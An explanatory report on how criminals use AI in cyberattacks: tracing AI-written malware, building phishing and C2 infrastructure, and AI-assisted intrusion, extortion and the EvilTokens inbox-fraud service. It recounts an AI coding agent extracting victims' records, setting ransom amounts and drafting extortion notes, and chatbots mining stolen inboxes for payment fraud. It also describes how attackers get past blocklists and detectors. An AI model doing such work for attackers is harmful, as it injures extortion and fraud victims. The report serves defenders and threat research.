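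Behavioural detection also still works, as it does against rewritten versions of OtterCookie. Unit 42 points out that the techniques for compromising a machine depend on that machine's technology, not the attacker's.

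## Can AI-written malware be recognised and traced?

Most AI-assisted malware contains no prompt or API key, because its makers used a model only while writing it. To tell whether AI was involved, analysts have to study the style of the code. Microsoft's March report lists five signs. Three of them are similar to signs that Microsoft (2025) described on 24 September 2025 in its analysis of a phishing campaign, whose attackers had probably used a model to help disguise their code.

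| Mark in the March 2026 report | Counterpart in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Emoji as status markers, such as green ticks for success and red crosses for errors | None |
| Conversational comments about what the program is doing and why | Wordy, generic comments in formal business language |
| Overlong names that restate the obvious | Descriptive, redundant names with random endings |
| Needless layers of reusable parts | Highly modular, over-engineered structure |
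| Inconsistent names for related things | None (the names followed one pattern) |

One comment in Coral Sleet's OtterCookie malware reads, "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". It sounds like a developer updating a colleague. Malware authors rarely have a reason to write like that, since the person who reads their code most closely will be a security analyst.

Models probably leave most of these marks because of how they are trained. Much of their training code comes from tutorials, documentation and public projects, where programmers explain their work to strangers. AI companies then train the models further to give answers that users find helpful, and comments, long names and green ticks help users read and run unfamiliar code. Needless layers may also come from training, because teaching examples tend to use general solutions rather than the shortest ones. Inconsistent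 names are more likely to come from piecemeal work, because someone who requests one component at a time may get a different name for the same thing in each.

### The phishing campaign behind the list

Microsoft detected the campaign on 18 August 2025. The attackers used a small business's compromised email account to send what looked like a shared PDF, mainly to organisations in the United States. The attachment was actually an image file containing code, which the attackers had disguised with business vocabulary. The code sent the victim to a web page and very likely on to a fake sign-in form.

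The disguise was unusual enough for Microsoft's analysts to suspect AI, so they used Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security work, to analyse the code. The output described the code as "not something a human would typically write from scratch" and listed five indicators of AI authorship. Three are in the table. The other two were a formulaic way of disguising the code and technically correct but unnecessary formalities in the file.

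Much of Microsoft's list therefore began as one AI system's assessment of one file. Microsoft reported no prompt, account or confession that could confirm it. *LCC-LLM* (2026), a paper on malware attribution, warns that AI analysis of malware can produce unsupported indicators and invented claims about threats. Models are also only moderately good at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a program. In *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at best 62 out of 100 on this task, against 46 for random guessing. Security Copilot is a different product and may do better, but its assessment needed outside confirmation.

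The two lists also conflict on naming. The 2025 list includes a consistent naming pattern as a sign of AI, and the 2026 list includes inconsistent naming. Both may be true of different models or ways of working, but an analyst who accepts both can find a sign of AI in many scripts.

Microsoft's email filters blocked the campaign without needing to establish whether AI wrote the code. Each message listed the same address as sender and recipient, the attachment posed as another file type, and the link led to a domain already associated with phishing. The filters also detected the code's disguise and the phishing site's tracking of visitors. Microsoft argued that AI-made disguises can help defenders, because their wordy names and redundant logic give filters something new to look for.

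### What a mark is worth

Honest programmers use the same AI tools, which leave the same signs in their code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared AI-assisted code in real projects with similar code written by people. The AI-assisted code had more comments, but most differences in structure were small.

Suppose a company has 10,000 scripts, of which 20 are malicious, and that the marks appear in 60% of the malicious scripts and 30% of the harmless ones. That makes 12 marked malicious scripts and 2,994 marked harmless ones, so only about 0.4% of marked scripts are malicious. An analyst would have to read about 250 marked scripts to find one malicious one, and would still miss the eight malicious scripts without marks.

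In this example the marks double the chance that a script is malicious, from 0.2% to 0.4%. The marks are more useful when there is already good reason for suspicion. If other evidence had narrowed the search to a group in which half the scripts were malicious, the same percentages would raise the chance for a marked script to two thirds. The marks become less useful as more honest programmers use AI, and once they are as common in harmless scripts as in malicious ones, they provide no information about malice.

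These marks are also easy to lose. Ordinary tools for shrinking code delete comments and shorten names, and compiling source code into a finished program also removes comments. An attacker can also tidy the code by hand. The absence of marks therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the malware, and a count of marked samples will miss the more careful users of AI.

### Automatic detectors

Researchers have trained software to find subtler patterns than emoji and comments. For *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million code samples in seven programming languages, written by people and by 43 AI models. Their best detector had an F1 score of about 99 out of 100 at separating human-written from AI-written code. F1 combines how often a detector is right when it assigns a program to a category with the share of that category's programs it finds.

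The detector performed well on the kinds of code it was trained on. A version trained only on solutions to programming problems scored 98 on other such solutions but 50 on general software.

The team also tested code from models that it had instructed or trained to write more like people. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 10% of this code. The team's own detector, trained partly on disguised samples, caught 92% of it and recognised 98% of human-written code. So a detector can be trained to recognise a known kind of disguise, but attackers can try others.

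*AICD Bench* was a harder test, with two million samples and 77 models. Detectors trained on programming problems in three languages had to judge research code and general software as well, some of it in new languages. All of them scored below random guessing. The average score fell from 63 on familiar material to 42 on code in a new language and 20 on code with a new purpose. When all the detectors made the same mistake, they had labelled human code as AI code.

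Better training can recover some of this loss. SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition, used a similar test. Competitors received 500,000 training samples, about 457,000 of them in Python, and had to classify code from unfamiliar languages and fields (*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). Chauhan and Nur trained a detector to depend less on particular words (*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). Its score fell from 99 on familiar code to 85 on the final test, a much smaller drop than in *AICD Bench*.

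Accuracy alone was misleading when they tried to identify the family of models behind each sample. A standard version of their system was right 88.4% of the time, but a system that always answered "human" would have done as well, because people had written 88.4% of the samples. The standard version's F1 score, averaged over all the categories, was under 9.

The competition also included code that people and models had written together (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026, *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*). Much AI-assisted malware is probably mixed in this way, since attackers often start from code they already have. In *AICD Bench*, the best detector recognised only 39% of mixed samples and misclassified another 58% as entirely machine-written.

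Neither *Droid* nor *AICD Bench* includes malware as a category. Malware would be code with a new purpose for these detectors, the kind of code on which the detectors in *AICD Bench* did worst. The detectors' scores on ordinary software are therefore a poor guide to how well they would work in a malware investigation.

### Recognising the author

Coding habits have long been a clue in attribution, the work of finding out who is behind an attack. Programmers tend to name things, indent lines and arrange the steps of a program in their own ways. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) describes these habits as persisting across projects and even programming languages, though reformatting or disguising the code makes them harder to use. Malware analysts use the study of these habits, called code stylometry, to compare a new sample with older ones already linked to a group.

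Software can often identify who wrote a piece of code. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which a classifier, a program trained to sort items into categories, picked the right author from 1,600 contest programmers 94% of the time. In their own test, they gave two general-purpose AI models one code sample from each of 500 C++ programmers on GitHub. The models then identified the author of a new sample about 65% of the time, compared with once in 500 for a random guess.

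Code is much harder to attribute to its author when it is very short, or when the problem leaves programmers so little choice that their solutions look alike. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) examined 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers and found that errors were concentrated in these two cases. Small malicious scripts can have both problems.

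On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Vlad recalled a colleague who could name the group behind a payload from how its imports, the lines that load outside code, were arranged. He argued that AI will end this kind of attribution, because the model that writes the program chooses the arrangement and a different prompt can change it. A group could alter its malware "three times a week", he said, with "no human hand" to leave a pattern. The host, Sherrod DeGrippo, called this an "anonymizing function for code".

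The direct evidence is mixed. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten Java samples in various ways, and a classifier still recognised the original project in about three quarters of 160 attempts. Both models are old, and current ones would probably hide more. The experiment also started with human code, while Vlad was talking about programs that a model writes from scratch. He is probably right about those, because they have no human layout to hide.

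Such code may instead reveal which model wrote it. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 programs from 20 models. In their main comparison, a classifier identified the right model for 86% of the original programs, 84% after software shortened the names in the code, and 80% after other software disguised the programs and then partly restored them. The researchers found that models differ in how they pass data through a program, and that this difference remains when names and formatting change. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), removing comments from C programs lowered the accuracy of several classifiers by only about two or three percentage points.

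These classifiers had an easier job than a malware analyst would. Tihanyi and his colleagues assumed that each program came from one of their 20 models, so their classifier would misattribute code from any other model. *AICD Bench* included code from models that its classifiers had not seen, and required them to identify only the model's family. Their average F1 score was 15 out of 100 for familiar models and 5 for new ones.

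Even if analysts correctly identify the model that wrote a piece of malware, that model has a great many users. Two unrelated groups that use the same model may also produce similar code, which could lead analysts to mistake them for one group. Tihanyi and his colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately copy another style to mislead investigators. Similar code has therefore become weaker evidence that two attacks share an author.

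### What still identifies a group

Investigators have always looked beyond code to identify attackers, using a group's infrastructure, targets, money and mistakes. AI affects each of these other clues differently. Code was already a poor guide to who was using OtterCookie, because several North Korean groups share the malware.

Vlad expects infrastructure to be the next clue to become less useful. He described an agent that could research domain sellers and set up 20 domains in 20 different ways, leaving no obvious pattern. Analysts could then no longer recognise a group by its favourite supplier. But the attackers would still have to pay for those domains and connect to them, and reusing any of them can link two attacks. In the August 2025 phishing campaign, the new disguise led to a domain with a known history.

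Targets are harder to vary, because they depend on what a group wants. On the podcast, Greg Schlomer said that Emerald Sleet had followed much the same approach for nearly a decade, going after government officials, policy experts and think tanks. AI can give the group better emails and new code without changing whose secrets the group is after. But several groups can target the same victims, so targets narrow the list of suspects without proving who was responsible.

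Stolen money can help trace attackers because it has to end up somewhere they can use it. If HexagonalRodent had rewritten its malware, the cryptocurrency it stole would still have gone to the same place. Following the money is of little use against spies who steal documents without selling anything.

AI also gives attackers new ways to make mistakes. The developers of VoidLink and those of the framework that Sophos found left their AI instructions where investigators could read them. Microsoft found that Jasper Sleet had used the same AI-generated photograph, with slight variations, for several invented job applicants. The similar photographs connected applicants who might each have seemed convincing alone.

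AI providers' records hold the most valuable new evidence. Depending on what a company keeps, they may show what a user asked for and when, which network address they used and how they paid. Investigators can compare those requests with the code from an attack, or they can start from known infrastructure and find matching accounts, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2024.

Research on students' work suggests why records like these could be better evidence than finished code. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) examined logs of 1,447 writing sessions and more than 1,500 programming sessions. The timing and size of additions distinguished work handed over entirely to AI from people's own work almost perfectly, and wrongly flagged under 0.5% of genuine work. The logs did not come from attackers, and although they show how someone worked, they do not identify the person. An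 AI provider can combine such a history with account details.

Attackers can still avoid leaving such a record by using stolen API keys or running a model themselves. If they split the work among several AI services, each company sees only part of it, and that part may look like ordinary programming.

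## How does AI help build attack infrastructure?

Before an attack, the attacker needs domains, websites, servers and accounts, including a C2 server if the attack uses malware. Many attackers add relay servers, which forward traffic so that only the relay's address appears to the victim's network.

Attackers have to keep replacing this infrastructure because security companies put malicious domains on blocklists, registrars (the companies that sell domain names) suspend them, and hosting firms shut down servers. Each replacement takes money, time and someone who knows how to make the parts work together. A small group could have too few skilled people to attack all the victims it could find.

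However, criminals can rent much of what they need. Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that appeared in August 2023, charged from $120 for ten days, according to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026). Customers picked fake sign-in pages from a menu, and the service hosted them. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) describes other sellers that offered mass email delivery and cheap virtual computers. AI therefore adds least where a beginner can already buy a working service for a few hundred dollars. It probably matters more for things nobody sells ready-made, such as a website for a made-up employer.

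Domains are cheap too. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, found that nearly half of about 14,500 domains that attackers had registered for phishing in 2023 and 2024 cost $2 or less. Registrars that let software register domains or open accounts had about five times as many malicious domains as others, after allowing for price and other differences. This is a correlation, but it suggests that attackers are drawn to registrars where they can automate these steps, which an ordinary script can do as well as an AI agent can.

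### Look-alike domains

In March 2026, Microsoft reported that attackers had used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to produce domain names resembling those of real brands and services. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces names, and the discriminator classifies a mixture of generated and real names as fake or real. Training uses the results to adjust both networks, so the generator's names become harder to detect and the discriminator gets better at detecting them. After many rounds, the generator's names have the letter patterns and word combinations of real domains, without anyone having written rules for them.

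An attacker could use a GAN to generate many domain names that look normal to a filter searching for random strings or known misspellings. Microsoft says this lets attackers create and rotate domains quickly for phishing, C2 and password theft. But it names no group or campaign that used a GAN and gives no example of a domain made with one.

Evidence from real attacks is hard to find elsewhere too. Most published work on the technique is research, starting with *DeepDGA* (2016), whose GAN learned from a list of a million popular websites. The names it generated also got past a different type of detector from the one it had trained against. Unlike the names Microsoft describes, however, they only had to look ordinary, not resemble a particular brand. Pregardier, Bianchi and colleagues wrote in *TITAN DGA* (2025) that existing generators of this kind often failed to produce realistic names.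 Defenders can use the technique as well. Valentim, Drago and colleagues studied it in *Augmenting phishing squatting detection with GANs* (2021) as a way to anticipate look-alike domains before they appear in attacks.

Attackers generate look-alike domain names in bulk. In four weeks of monitoring, *PhishReplicant* (2023) found 3,498 that attackers had registered, and 2,821 of these became phishing sites within a month. A short script with a list of brands and common words can produce such names, so these counts don't show whether attackers used GANs.

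In July 2025, Tycoon2FA's web addresses contained random strings, but by December they contained recognisable words, many of them software terms. Microsoft thinks the service did this to make victims less suspicious and to evade detectors that look for randomness. A GAN would bring much the same benefits and may produce better names, but Microsoft doesn't mention AI in its account of the service, which suggests that attackers were managing without one.

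Registrars rarely block even crude look-alike domains. When Nosyk and colleagues tried to order domain names containing famous brands, only two of the 31 registrars they examined refused.

### Convincing websites

A fake sign-in page has to look convincing and record what the victim types. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can build pages that do both. They had 14 models imitate the Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo sign-in pages, then ran the pages to see whether they captured and stored a login. They compared these pages with 64 phishing kits, which are packages of ready-made files, that criminals had used in real attacks.

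Only 38.7% of the AI-built pages that loaded worked from beginning to end, compared with 57.8% of the kits. The most common fault was that the page accepted a password but never saved it, which isn't visible on the screen. An attacker who couldn't read the code might not discover this until a whole campaign had collected no passwords. The pages also weren't very good copies, and people who compared them with the originals rated their similarity at 2.02 out of 5 on average.

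Success rates varied widely between models. Three of the stronger ones beat the kits, with rates between 70.9% and 89.7%. Models with their safeguards removed rarely got above 45.4%, so an attacker would have done better to talk a capable model into helping than to use a weak one that never refuses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was one of the best performers. Newer models had long overtaken it by the time the study appeared, so current ones would probably do better still.

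The study assumed the attacker doesn't edit the code and didn't cover domains or hosting, so it shows that AI can replace the web developer, but not that it can run the rest of the operation. Unit 42 has seen attackers try to automate more of the operation, using AI platforms and simple website builders to copy brands and publish phishing pages in large numbers.

### Servers, relays and fault-finding

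Microsoft says attackers also use AI models to design and configure C2 servers, relays and remote-access links. If defenders find and block a relay's address, the attacker can put another relay in front of the same C2 server. But the attacker has to set up each extra machine, and one wrong setting can break the connection or reveal the server behind it.

AI may save attackers the most effort in troubleshooting. A beginner may spend days on an error that an experienced administrator can often trace from the message. A chatbot can explain each error message and suggest a fix within seconds. Microsoft concludes that this lowers the technical barrier for weaker groups and speeds up deployment. That is plausible, but Microsoft provides no measurements and names only one group, Coral Sleet, in connection with infrastructure.

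AI companies have trouble spotting such requests because honest administrators ask the same questions. After Expel reported that HexagonalRodent had used ChatGPT, OpenAI said a small number of accounts had asked about subjects with legitimate uses, including server security and troubleshooting. OpenAI, which could see only its own services, called this use limited and said its models had refused or redirected more openly malicious requests.

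HexagonalRodent made security mistakes even with AI's help. It misconfigured a database and left it exposed, which is how Expel got its figures on stolen wallets. The group also hosted one fake company's website on the same server as its malware controls, which let Expel connect the two.

### Coral Sleet's fake companies

AI can fake a website for an invented company more easily than it can copy a bank's, because visitors have no original to compare it with. The site only has to look like it belongs to a plausible small business. A group that poses as a recruiter can use such a site to reassure suspicious applicants who look up the company.

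Coral Sleet is Microsoft's main example for both infrastructure and malware. Its agentic workflow covers a fake company's website, the servers and the malware. If the tools work reliably, the group can set up all three together and replace them when someone exposes the fraud.

Microsoft also saw Coral Sleet using development platforms, online services that let programmers publish a website or application within minutes. The group used them for staging (getting files into position for an attack), testing and C2. Many legitimate businesses use such platforms, so the platforms' addresses have a good reputation and a company can't easily block them all. According to Microsoft, using these platforms makes the group's campaigns easier to refresh and much harder to detect. Microsoft presents this as an example of AI-assisted infrastructure but doesn't say what AI did on the platforms, how many sites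 the group built or how long they lasted.

Expel describes a similar operation in more detail, run by a group called HexagonalRodent, which may not be the same group as Coral Sleet. HexagonalRodent built websites with AI and invented leadership teams, with a LinkedIn account for each executive and AI-generated portraits for many of them. It advertised jobs on career sites and wrote to applicants from company email addresses. In one case it registered a company in Mexico. Expel also found a site that spread the malware and traced it to Anima, an AI website builder, but couldn't confirm that the site belonged to HexagonalRodent.

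Even with AI, the front companies took considerable time and resources, and one applicant who noticed the malware could ruin the effort. AI can quickly produce the website and portraits, but a new LinkedIn account still takes time to look established, and a company registration still has to go through a government office. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Vlad described an agent that sets up 20 unrelated domains. He was warning about what AI makes possible and did not say he had seen Coral Sleet do this.

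### SesameOp: an AI service as a relay

Attackers can also use an AI company's servers in place of their own. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), published on 3 November, describes a backdoor that Microsoft's incident response team found in July. The intruders had been in the victim's network for several months, and Microsoft judged that they wanted long-term access for spying.

The SesameOp backdoor communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API, which developers used to build custom assistants. The attackers needed only the API's ability to store messages, which they used to leave encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The backdoor collected the commands, ran them on the victim's machine and put the encrypted results back in the account.

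No AI model wrote or chose any of the commands. OpenAI's review found that the account made only limited calls to the interface and used no models. SesameOp therefore differs from LAMEHUG, which needed a model's answers to work. Another online service that stores messages could have served the same purpose.

The attackers therefore didn't need to run a C2 server that the backdoor contacted directly. The backdoor's traffic went to OpenAI, and many companies allow such traffic because their employees use OpenAI's products. A blocklist of malicious domains would not have stopped this traffic, since the domain belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI disabled the account and its key after Microsoft shared its findings. OpenAI was already planning to retire the interface in August 2026, but attackers can use the same design with another service.

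### Turnover against blocklists

Attackers can defeat a blocklist by replacing domains faster than the list adds them, even if every entry is correct. In a hypothetical case, a list adds each domain 24 hours after its first use, but the attackers discard each one after 12 hours. Every domain is therefore listed 12 hours after the attackers have stopped using it. Over 30 days, they would spend $120 on 60 domains at $2 each, and the list would never block one while it was in use.

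If the list took only six hours to add a domain, it would cover the second half of each domain's life, and the attackers would have to switch domains twice as often to escape it. The outcome depends on whether defenders can list a domain faster than attackers can replace it. AI could help attackers by reducing the work each replacement takes.

Real blocklists can be much slower than the invented one. Lim, Mok and colleagues examined 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024 in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025). For domains that attackers registered themselves, the median time from registration to listing was 16.3 days. Some of these domains probably sat unused at first, so victims may have been exposed for less time. After listing, phishing domains stayed reachable for another 11.5 days on average. Nosyk and colleagues measured only about an hour between listing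 and suspension, but they had selected recently registered domains that were gone within a month. They also found that quick suspension did little to deter attackers from using a registrar, probably because even a short-lived site can collect valuable passwords.

Some campaigns last only hours. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated email fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours.

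The clearest recent figures on infrastructure turnover come from Tycoon2FA, which created large numbers of temporary web addresses under each domain it owned. These addresses often lasted only 24 to 72 hours, while the domains could stay registered for weeks or months. Microsoft says this turnover made it harder to build reliable blocklists. According to Trend Micro, the service had used more than 24,000 domains since 2023. *Tycoon 2FA Strikes Back* (Whitcombe, 2026) reports that the service was interrupted for about two weeks after Microsoft, Europol and their partners seized 330 domains on 4 March 2026. None of these accounts attributes the speed to AI.

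In April 2026, Microsoft described a campaign in which it saw attackers use AI. The attackers abused device code sign-in, which is meant for devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions and printers. Normally, the device shows a short code, and its owner enters it on a computer or phone to approve the sign-in. The attackers instead started the sign-in themselves and persuaded victims to approve it, which gave the attackers access to the victims' accounts without stealing a password. The codes expire after 15 minutes, so the attackers' system generated each one only when a victim clicked a link.

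The attackers ran thousands of short-lived servers on a commercial cloud platform to handle these sign-ins. Microsoft calls the infrastructure "AI-driven", but the only specific use of generative AI it describes is writing emails suited to each victim's job. Ordinary automation could account for the servers, and Microsoft doesn't say how long each one lasted. Device-code phishing was fairly new. In its review of the first quarter, Microsoft had seen only early signs of it, at a smaller scale than other email threats.

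The measurements of infrastructure turnover and the reports of AI use therefore come from different campaigns, and nobody has yet published figures showing how much AI speeds up replacement. Faster blocklists would have solved only part of the problem in the April campaign. The attackers sent victims through hijacked legitimate websites and well-known cloud services, and finally to Microsoft's own sign-in page, which companies that use Microsoft accounts can't practically block.

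## What is AI used for inside a breached network?

An intruder who breaks into a company usually starts on one computer or account and knows little about the rest of the network. There may be thousands of other machines, with names that only the company's staff understand, and the valuable files could be on any of them. So the intruder has a lot to read: lists of machines and accounts, settings, activity logs and error messages.

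Microsoft reports that attackers use AI to get through this reading faster. Its phrase "on-demand research assistant" suggests a back-and-forth in which the intruder gives a model information from the network, the model explains it or suggests something to try, and the intruder tries it. A search engine could already explain an unfamiliar product, but a model can also analyze the victim's own data, for instance by picking out the 20 accounts in a list of 3,000 that probably belong to administrators.

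Microsoft lists uses of AI at each of the seven post-compromise stages. It says only in general terms that humans control objectives, targeting and deployment, so the last column below is an inference from its account.

| Stage | What the attacker must work out | What AI shortens | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | What the network contains and which parts matter | Summarising settings, logs and folders; explaining unfamiliar systems | Gathers the information and decides where to look next |
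| Lateral movement | Which other machines are within reach and worth reaching | Analysing how systems trust each other; ranking targets | Chooses a target and makes the move |
| Persistence | How to keep access without attracting attention | Finding options that suit the victim's systems; adapting scripts | Picks a method and installs it |
| Privilege escalation | Which account or setting leads to more powerful permissions | Analysing accounts and groups; explaining failed attempts | Decides which attempt is worth the risk |
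| Collection | Where the valuable data is | Turning a general aim into searches; summarising files and emails | Sets the aim and copies the data |
| Exfiltration | How much to take and how to get it out | Identifying the most valuable part; assessing obstacles | Starts the transfer |
| Impact | What the data is worth, and to whom | Sorting the data; suggesting a ransom; writing demands | Makes the threat and collects the money |

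Discovery, lateral movement and privilege escalation are largely parts of the same problem. An intruder on a receptionist's computer may want to control the domain controller, the server that checks sign-ins across a Windows network. The receptionist's account doesn't have that power, so the intruder compares long lists of who may use what, looking for a chain of machines and accounts that leads to an account that does. Having a model do the comparison saves an experienced attacker time, but it probably helps a beginner more, because a beginner might not recognise the important entry at all.

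Microsoft says AI speeds up attackers' decisions and troubleshooting during lateral movement "rather than automating movement itself". For persistence, it says attackers use AI to make their existing methods more reliable and harder to notice, not to invent new ones.

According to Microsoft, attackers use AI to judge which ways of keeping access are least likely to trigger alerts. But a model's information about security products comes mainly from public material, and it doesn't include how a particular company has set up its own unless the intruder finds and provides those details. Its advice may therefore be wrong, and a failed attempt may set off an alarm that gives the intruder away. If the model correctly explains why one attempt to gain permissions failed, though, the intruder may avoid several more failures that defenders could have noticed.

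AI can also make a theft less conspicuous by helping the intruder find the data that matters. Someone may notice 500 gigabytes leaving the network, but with a model's help the intruder might need to take only five.

Microsoft names no group or incident in this part of its report, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a case that resembles Microsoft's description. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Chinese threat actor that used Claude during a nine-month campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The actor used Claude to help analyse what it had learned about its targets and plan lateral movement, among other things. The actor appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems.

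Anthropic found that the actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups attackers' methods by broad goal. This count measures how widely the actor used Claude but not how much Claude helped. The actor already had expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, and might have got into the same systems without AI, though more slowly.

### What the saved time is worth

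Microsoft says AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need for analysis, but gives no figures.

Suppose an intrusion takes 40 hours from first access until the data leaves the network. The intruder spends 24 of those hours on analysis and 16 on everything else, such as running scans, moving between machines and copying files. If AI cuts the analysis by three quarters, to 6 hours, the whole intrusion takes 22 hours and is about 1.8 times as fast.

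Suppose the company's security team needs 30 hours from the first access to notice the intruder and contain the attack. The team would contain the 40-hour intrusion with 10 hours to spare, but it would contain the 22-hour one 8 hours after the data was taken, even though the team is no slower.

The result depends heavily on how much of the work is analysis. If analysis took only 8 of the 40 hours, the same three-quarters cut would save 6 hours, and the team would still be in time. In the original intrusion, even a model that did all the analysis instantly would leave 16 hours of other work, so the intruder could be at most 2.5 times as fast. If wrong advice from the model delayed the intruder by more than 8 hours, the team would again be in time.

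Saving 18 hours would hardly have mattered to the spies behind the SesameOp backdoor, who had been in their victim's network for several months. A criminal who works for money, however, can use the saved time to attack other victims. In 400 hours, the hypothetical intruder could complete 10 intrusions without AI and 18 with it.

### Why stolen data suits AI

AI may help attackers most after they have stolen the data, because they can copy far more than they can read. Spending one minute on each of a million stolen files would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Without AI, attackers can search for obvious words such as "password" or "confidential", but they would miss a damaging email that contains none of them.

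The material may also be in a language the thief doesn't know, or about a business the thief doesn't understand, and a model can help with both. For example, a Russian-speaking criminal with a French hospital's files would once have needed a translator and someone who knew which records the hospital was legally required to protect.

Mistakes matter less here than inside the network. The attacker can go through the files on another computer, which the victim's security products don't monitor, and can ask the AI again if a summary makes no sense.

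Anthropic found someone using Claude to process logs that ordinary password-stealing malware had collected from infected computers. The user had Claude sort the websites each victim visited into categories, rank the victim's interests and build a profile of their behaviour. A criminal with thousands of these logs can use such profiles to decide which people are worth attacking further.

Microsoft reports that attackers also use AI in extortion to work out ransom amounts, find the most sensitive material and write demands that fit the victim. The right amount depends on how much money the victim has and what it most fears, whether that is a regulator, a competitor or its own employees. Attackers can often find this information in the stolen files. They also use chatbots to communicate with victims, so one criminal could negotiate with several companies at once.

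If thieves have a model to search a company's huge, disorganised archive, the company can rely much less on the archive's size and disorder to keep them from finding the most harmful document.

### The August 2025 extortion case

The best-documented example is an operation that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. One cybercriminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool, to steal data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic, the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Unlike traditional ransomware attackers, the criminal did not encrypt files and relied only on the threat to publish the stolen data.

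Claude Code extracted thousands of individual records from the data, including addresses, bank details and medical information. It also analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. It then wrote ransom notes that gave exact financial figures and employee counts and threatened consequences under the regulations of each victim's industry. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, and the criminal made them appear when the victim's machines started up.

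For each victim, the tool also drew up a "profit plan". The options included blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals and extorting individuals whose details were in it. Anthropic's staff wrote a simulated example, resembling the real plans, for an organisation with donors. Its options include threatening to reveal employees' salaries and selling the donor list. Someone putting such a plan together by hand would have to read the accounts, payroll and donor records, and know a little about each.

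The report is slightly inconsistent about the size of the demands. One passage gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but another says that some demands exceeded $500,000, as does Anthropic's shorter account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). Neither document says whether any victim paid. Anthropic calls the ransom amounts "optimal", but without knowing what victims paid, nobody can tell whether the model set better amounts than an experienced extortionist would have.

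The case is strong evidence that criminals were already using AI in this way, because Anthropic could see the requests and the answers. Microsoft describes AI as a research assistant, but here Claude Code carried out parts of the break-ins itself. Anthropic closed the criminal's accounts and began building an automatic screening tool for this kind of activity.

### EvilTokens, an inbox-analysis service

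The criminal in Anthropic's case had to set up the tool and write instructions for it. By 2026, others could rent something similar. EvilTokens, a service launched that February, had a chatbot that searched a victim's inbox for ways to commit fraud.

Microsoft announced on 22 September that it had taken the service offline. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026), a Microsoft executive cited the case again at a summit in New Delhi on 23 October. Microsoft had linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at more than 10,000 organisations. That is little more than one inbox per organisation, but one may be enough if it belongs to someone who pays invoices. An attacker can learn from it whom the company owes, how much, when it usually pays and how its suppliers write.

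EvilTokens' customers mostly wanted to commit this kind of payment fraud, known as business email compromise. One of the service's most popular features gave them access to victims' inboxes by abusing device code sign-in, as attackers did in the campaign Microsoft described in April. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that customers could sometimes keep their access even after the victim changed the password.

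The chatbot could then summarise and translate emails, find conversations about money, and work out who held which role and who trusted whom. Customers could use ready-made requests to search for wire transfers, suppliers' invoices and employees who could move money. The service could also recommend a type of fraud and draft a message in the name of a trusted contact. Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit said AI helped criminals decide "who to target, who to impersonate" and how to get the most money.

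Microsoft said that criminals used to take days or weeks to go through an inbox, and that EvilTokens largely automated the job within minutes. It published no measurements to support this, but the claim is plausible because current models can summarise a long email exchange in seconds. Speed matters more here than in reading a stolen archive, because a thief who wants to send a false invoice from a real account has to do so before the victim notices the intrusion and closes the account.

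Translation helped the service's customers work across borders. Most victims were in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and France. SpyCloud, a security company that supported the takedown, identified compromised email domains from 79 countries (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). Victims included real estate firms, banks and healthcare providers (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*).

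Customers paid $1,500 to join and then $500 a month. Kapko reports that about 1,000 criminals used the service, or roughly one for every 12 compromised inboxes. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in revenue to the operators.

The harm is much harder to measure. Microsoft could link only 13 FBI complaints to EvilTokens, with total losses of about $1.7 million. That is about $130,000 per complaint, enough to pay for more than 20 years of the service. Victims probably report large losses more often than small ones, so the average fraud may have been smaller. Microsoft considers the total an underestimate because many victims never report a fraud and investigators can't always link a report to a specific service.

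None of these figures shows how much the AI contributed. Criminals committed this kind of fraud long before chatbots existed, and Microsoft has not said how many of the 12,000 inboxes the chatbot analysed. The fees suggest that customers found the whole package useful, though some may have paid mainly for the sign-in trick.

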